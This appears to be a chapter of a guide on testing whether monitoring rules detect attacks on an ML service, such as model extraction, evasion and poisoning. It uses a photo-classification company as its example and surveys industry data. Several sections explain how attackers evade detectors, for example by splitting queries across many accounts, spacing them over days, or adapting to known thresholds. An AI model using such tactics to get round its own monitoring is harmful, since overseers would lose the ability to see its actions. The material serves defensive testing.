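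## Testing whether the monitoring detects attacks

If a monitoring rule has never raised an alert, either nobody has attacked the service or the rule doesn't work. The operator can find out which by testing the rules before relying on them. This takes three kinds of test: running the rules on past traffic, adding simulated attacks to that traffic, and asking people who know the rules to get past them.

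### Replaying past traffic

In a replay, the operator runs the rules over stored records in their original order. The operator must compare each query with a baseline built only from earlier records. Otherwise, the baseline for the November sale would already include the sale. The operator should also replay weeks that nobody used to set the thresholds. For the photo company, a few ordinary weeks plus the sale would show the average number of alerts and the number on the worst day, which matters when one analyst can check only 18 accounts.

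Some alerts in a replay will be real attacks that nobody noticed at the time. For a noisy rule, 3.6 attackers among 204 alerts barely change the false-alarm rate. But if a precise rule raises two true alerts and two false ones a day, counting all four as false doubles its apparent false-alarm rate. Someone therefore has to check which alerts were real attacks.

The company can replay only the data it has stored. Its 180 days of records are enough to test a new volume rule, but testing a new similarity encoder requires the photos themselves, most of which it keeps for only seven days.

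### Adding simulated attacks

For each type of attack, the company writes a script that imitates an attacker. It runs the script against a copy of the model so that the labels, scores and processing times are real. It then merges the resulting records into the replay under new account numbers, and repeats the attack with different start times, speeds and numbers of accounts. One evasion run should submit only one finished photo, since some attackers do all their practising elsewhere.

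Testing with merged records checks only the rules. To test the logging too, the company has to send some attacks through the live service from its own test accounts. It must exclude those accounts' corrections from the weekly retraining so that the poisoning test doesn't corrupt the model.

Five measures describe the results:

- The detection rate for each attack, because an average over all attacks can hide one that always succeeds.
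- The number of queries, or hours, until the first alert.
- The damage done by then, such as the share of labels the attacker has collected.
- The number of alerts a day on the same traffic, with the same thresholds.
- The share of planned events that the log actually recorded.

To calculate the share of events the log recorded, the script keeps its own list of what it did. Suppose it sends 900 photos and 100 corrections, and the log contains all the photos but only 40 of the corrections. The overall share is 94%, but the log is missing most of the evidence of a poisoning attack.

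The other results might look like this after 20 runs of each attack:

| Simulated attack | Runs detected | Median point of the first alert | Damage by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction, 50,000 photos from one account | 20 | 2,000 photos, 3 hours | 4% of the labels |
| Evasion, 1,750 versions of one handbag | 18 | 60 photos, 20 minutes | None yet |
| Poisoning, 100 false corrections from 50 accounts | 15 | 70 corrections, 5 days | None before the retraining |
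| Membership inference, 300 possible training photos | 6 | No alert | All 300 photos tested |

These medians count a missed run as later than any detected one. If the company averaged only the six membership inference runs that it detected, it might report that the alert comes after 40 photos on average, although most runs finished without an alert. Twenty runs also give only a rough estimate of the detection rate. With 18 of 20 evasion runs detected, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%.

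### One account or a hundred

In the extraction test, the first alert comes after 2,000 of the 50,000 photo queries the attacker needs, when 4% of the data has already left. If the attacker spreads the same queries over 100 accounts, each account sends only 500, and a rule that requires 2,000 from one account never fires.

| How the attacker sends 50,000 photos | First alert | Data gone by then |
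|---|---|---|
| One account, three days | The account reaches 2,000 photos | 4% |
| 100 accounts, three days, judged singly | None | 100% |
| 100 accounts, three days, linked by a payment card | The group reaches 15,000 photos in a day | 30% |
| 100 accounts, five days, linked by a payment card | None from volume | 100% |
| 100 accounts opened in one afternoon | The burst of sign-ups | 0% |

The group's limit has to be much higher than 2,000 because 100 average customers together send 10,000 photos a day. Here the company sets the limit at one and a half times that, or 15,000. An attacker who spreads the attack over five days sends 10,000 a day, so the group's volume looks normal.

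Spreading the queries across many accounts can also make a bad rule look good. Suppose a rule flags 1% of ordinary accounts each day, and the attacker's accounts look ordinary. If the attacker uses 100 accounts for three days, there is a 95% chance that the rule flags at least one of them and the test records a detection. But the rule does no better than chance, and an analyst who closed the flagged account would stop only 1% of the campaign. The company should run the same test on 100 ordinary accounts and compare the results. It should count a campaign as detected only if the alert helps analysts find the attacker's other accounts.

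The 4% also assumes that someone acts immediately. If the alert arrives at 17:30 and an analyst reads it at 09:30 the next morning, the single account will have collected about 13,000 labels, or 26%. Early labels may also be more useful than later ones. When Krishna and colleagues copied a question-answering model, a fiftieth of the queries gave a copy only 5.9 percentage points less accurate. The company can measure how useful the early labels are by training a copy on the first 2,000 and testing its accuracy.

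### A red team that knows the rules

Scripts only repeat attacks that the company can already describe. A red team should get the detection rules and thresholds, because attacks adapted to a published detector usually evade it. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) describes such adaptive attacks as now a foundation of AI red teaming. The team also needs a fixed budget, say $2,000, 200 accounts and two weeks, and a definition of success, such as getting an altered handbag labelled "permitted" before anyone suspends the account.

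The company then fixes the weaknesses the red team found and lets the team try again. If the team succeeds for $200 in the first round and $1,500 in the second, the monitoring has failed twice but has made the attack much more expensive. The analysts on duty shouldn't know the test dates, because the test covers their decisions as well as the detection rules. One manager should know, so that nobody mistakes the test for a real attack and reports it to the police.

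One round of testing goes out of date quickly for AI agents, which use tools to carry out multi-step tasks. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that agents combine tools and data sources as they run, so the conditions behind an incident may never have existed during testing. An operator that gives its agent a new email tool should repeat the prompt injection tests with that tool.

OpenAI has published results from simulated attacks on its own models. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026) reports that attempts to extract the models' hidden reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. These rates measure how well the models resist attacks, not how well monitoring detects them, because an attack can fail without anyone noticing it.

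### How much zero false alarms can prove

Suppose a rule's true false-alarm rate is $f$. The chance that it raises no alerts in $n$ independent innocent cases is $(1-f)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $f$ that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-f)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad f \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If the photo company replays 300 harmless bulk uploads and gets no alerts, the false-alarm rate for such uploads could still be as high as 1%. A tester would need at least 3,000 independent harmless requests with no false alarms to support a rate below 0.1%, the figure Anthropic gives for its distillation classifiers.

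Independent cases are hard to get because the same customers appear every day and mostly behave the same way. A 28-day replay of 20,000 accounts contains 560,000 account-days. If none raised an alert and the account-days were independent, the upper bound would be about one false alarm every nine days. If each account counts as only one case, the bound is 3 in 20,000 a day, or three false alarms daily.

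The same formula, 3/n, applies to missed attacks. If the monitoring detects all 20 extraction runs, its true miss rate could still be about 14% (the formula gives 15%, which is slightly too high for so few runs). The simulated attacks may also be easier to detect than real ones, and running more of them would not correct for that.

Real attackers are too rare for the company to measure the detection rate from them. With 4 hostile accounts among 20,000, it would have to investigate about 15,000 randomly chosen accounts to expect to find three of them. A pilot month without a confirmed attack therefore gives almost no evidence about the detection rate.

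### Rules that fall silent

A rule can pass every test and still stop working a month later because another part of the system has changed. If an engineer renames the log field "label" to "predicted_label", a rule that counts prohibited labels may find none and raise no alert. A retrained model might split "medicines" into two labels, so that neither reaches the old threshold. New fingerprinting software might produce codes that don't match the stored ones, so that every photo would look new. On a dashboard, each of these failures looks the same as a week with little suspicious activity.

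When a rule that usually produces many alerts goes silent, that suggests it has stopped working. If a rule averages 17 alerts a day and they arrive independently, the chance of a day with none is about 1 in 24 million. But a rule that averages one alert a week has a 5% chance of producing none for three weeks, so an attacker could have three weeks to work before the silence looks suspicious.

The company can use a scheduled test to check rules that rarely trigger an alert. Once a day, at a random time, a test account sends sixty versions of one photo, and an engineer gets a message if no alert follows within an hour. This test shows only that the rule still recognises that one pattern, so the company should also rerun the full set of simulated attacks after each retraining or change to the log. It should also raise an alert when a field is suddenly empty in more records than usual.

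Slow attacks need a longer test. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that the six months for which EU law requires logs to be kept may end before anyone recognises a gradual compromise. If a simulated poisoning campaign takes seven months to trigger an alert, logs kept for only 180 days won't show how it began.

### How many organisations look for attacks

Microsoft's interviews found that most organisations lacked the right tools. Two years later, in *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 139 practitioners about attacks they had encountered. Twenty-four (17.3%) said that someone had circumvented one of their AI systems, but only five described an attack on machine learning, of which three were evasion and two were poisoning.

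Even some of those five are doubtful. Two of the evasion cases were image recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, and the respondents weren't sure anyone had caused them on purpose. In one poisoning case, a partner's employees who labelled training data felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work, which a query log wouldn't show. Another respondent traced a malware detector's decline after training to a badly configured filter.

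Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 91 practitioners for *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*. Of these, 77% said they monitored their production systems, mostly for accuracy, speed and use of computing resources. Security and privacy violations, including poisoning and model theft, made up 11% of the problems they reported. About 40% said that finding and fixing a problem took between three days and more than a week. The handbag seller, who needs only three days to collect 50,000 labels, could finish in that time.

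Naveed and colleagues also cite a survey of 188 practitioners that found most production models aren't monitored at all. The two results are compatible, since a practitioner who monitors one model out of five would answer "yes" when asked about monitoring. The 91 respondents were also volunteers, many recruited through LinkedIn, and people who care about monitoring were probably more likely to answer.

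The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *GenAI Incident Response guide* (2025) cites a McKinsey survey in which fewer than half of organisations were working to reduce the security risks of generative AI. None of these figures measures how many organisations look for extraction or evasion in their logs, and that share is probably well below 77%. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) reports that practitioners struggle to evaluate the security of their own models, so organisations that do look for these attacks may not know how well they detect them.

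### How real attacks came to light

Public collections of incidents are a poor guide to how victims noticed attacks. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024, since updated) compares nine of them as of July 2026, ranging from 31 entries to more than 16,600. Most rely on media articles instead of reports from the affected organisations, so they are unlikely to include an attack that a company detected and stopped quietly. The one collection built on anonymous reports, from *When Your AI Becomes a Target* (Grosse et al., 2024), has 32 incidents, many of which happened because someone had neglected standard security practices.

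Large totals of attack scenarios can also be misleading. In *Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems*, Tidjon and Khomh (2022) studied 89 "real-world" attack scenarios, though the sources they list add up to 88: 60 from the AI Incident Database, 15 from ATLAS and 13 from the literature. The ATLAS scenarios include demonstrations by researchers who published their own attacks, so nobody had to detect them for them to be recorded.

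The individual accounts in the survey by Grosse and colleagues are more informative. One respondent had seen poisoning and evasion during a penetration test, which is an authorised attack. Another respondent's company had noticed a precursor of evasion, in which users tried different comments to learn what triggered its spam and abuse models and then shared the results with others.

The model providers found the distillation campaigns in their own traffic, sometimes with help from other companies, but it is less clear how quickly they found them. In the July campaign against OpenAI, an alert at the peak would have come almost three weeks after the earliest activity the company found, and the campaign may have started before that.

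Early estimates of an attack's size can be far too low. According to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, Anthropic first accused Alibaba of sending 28.8 million queries through more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. The September total was over 151 million, so at least 122 million queries either came after 5 June or were missing from the first count.

### Who has the data on detection rates

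Bieringer and colleagues write that nobody yet knows how to monitor AI systems to catch the largest share of attacks with limited resources. Almost all published detection rates come from laboratories and simulations. Model providers hold most of the field data, including query logs, links between accounts and records of bans, and cloud platforms and aggregators hold some of the rest.

Providers mostly publish information about prevention. Anthropic, for example, estimates a 90 to 99% fall in harvested data, but that figure doesn't measure the share of campaigns the company detects. No provider can calculate that share from its own cases, because they don't include the attacks it missed. It could estimate the share by having a red team run disguised campaigns against the live service and counting how many its analysts found.

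Pustozerova and colleagues, who drew on 23 experts, find relatively few documented incidents outside research. They cite studies in which attackers preferred phishing and stolen passwords to attacks optimised against a model. This may be true of evasion, though undetected evasion would also result in few documented incidents. It does not fit extraction well, because in the past year Anthropic alone reported well over 100 million distillation queries.

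Better sharing has support among the people who would have to do it. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields to rank possible improvements. Sharing information about incidents ranked second for importance, and specifications for top-tier red teaming ranked second for cost-effectiveness. Several of the paper's authors disclose that they work for Irregular, a company that sells red teaming. Without revealing its rules, a provider could start by publishing how many test campaigns of each type it ran, how many its analysts found and how long they took to find them.
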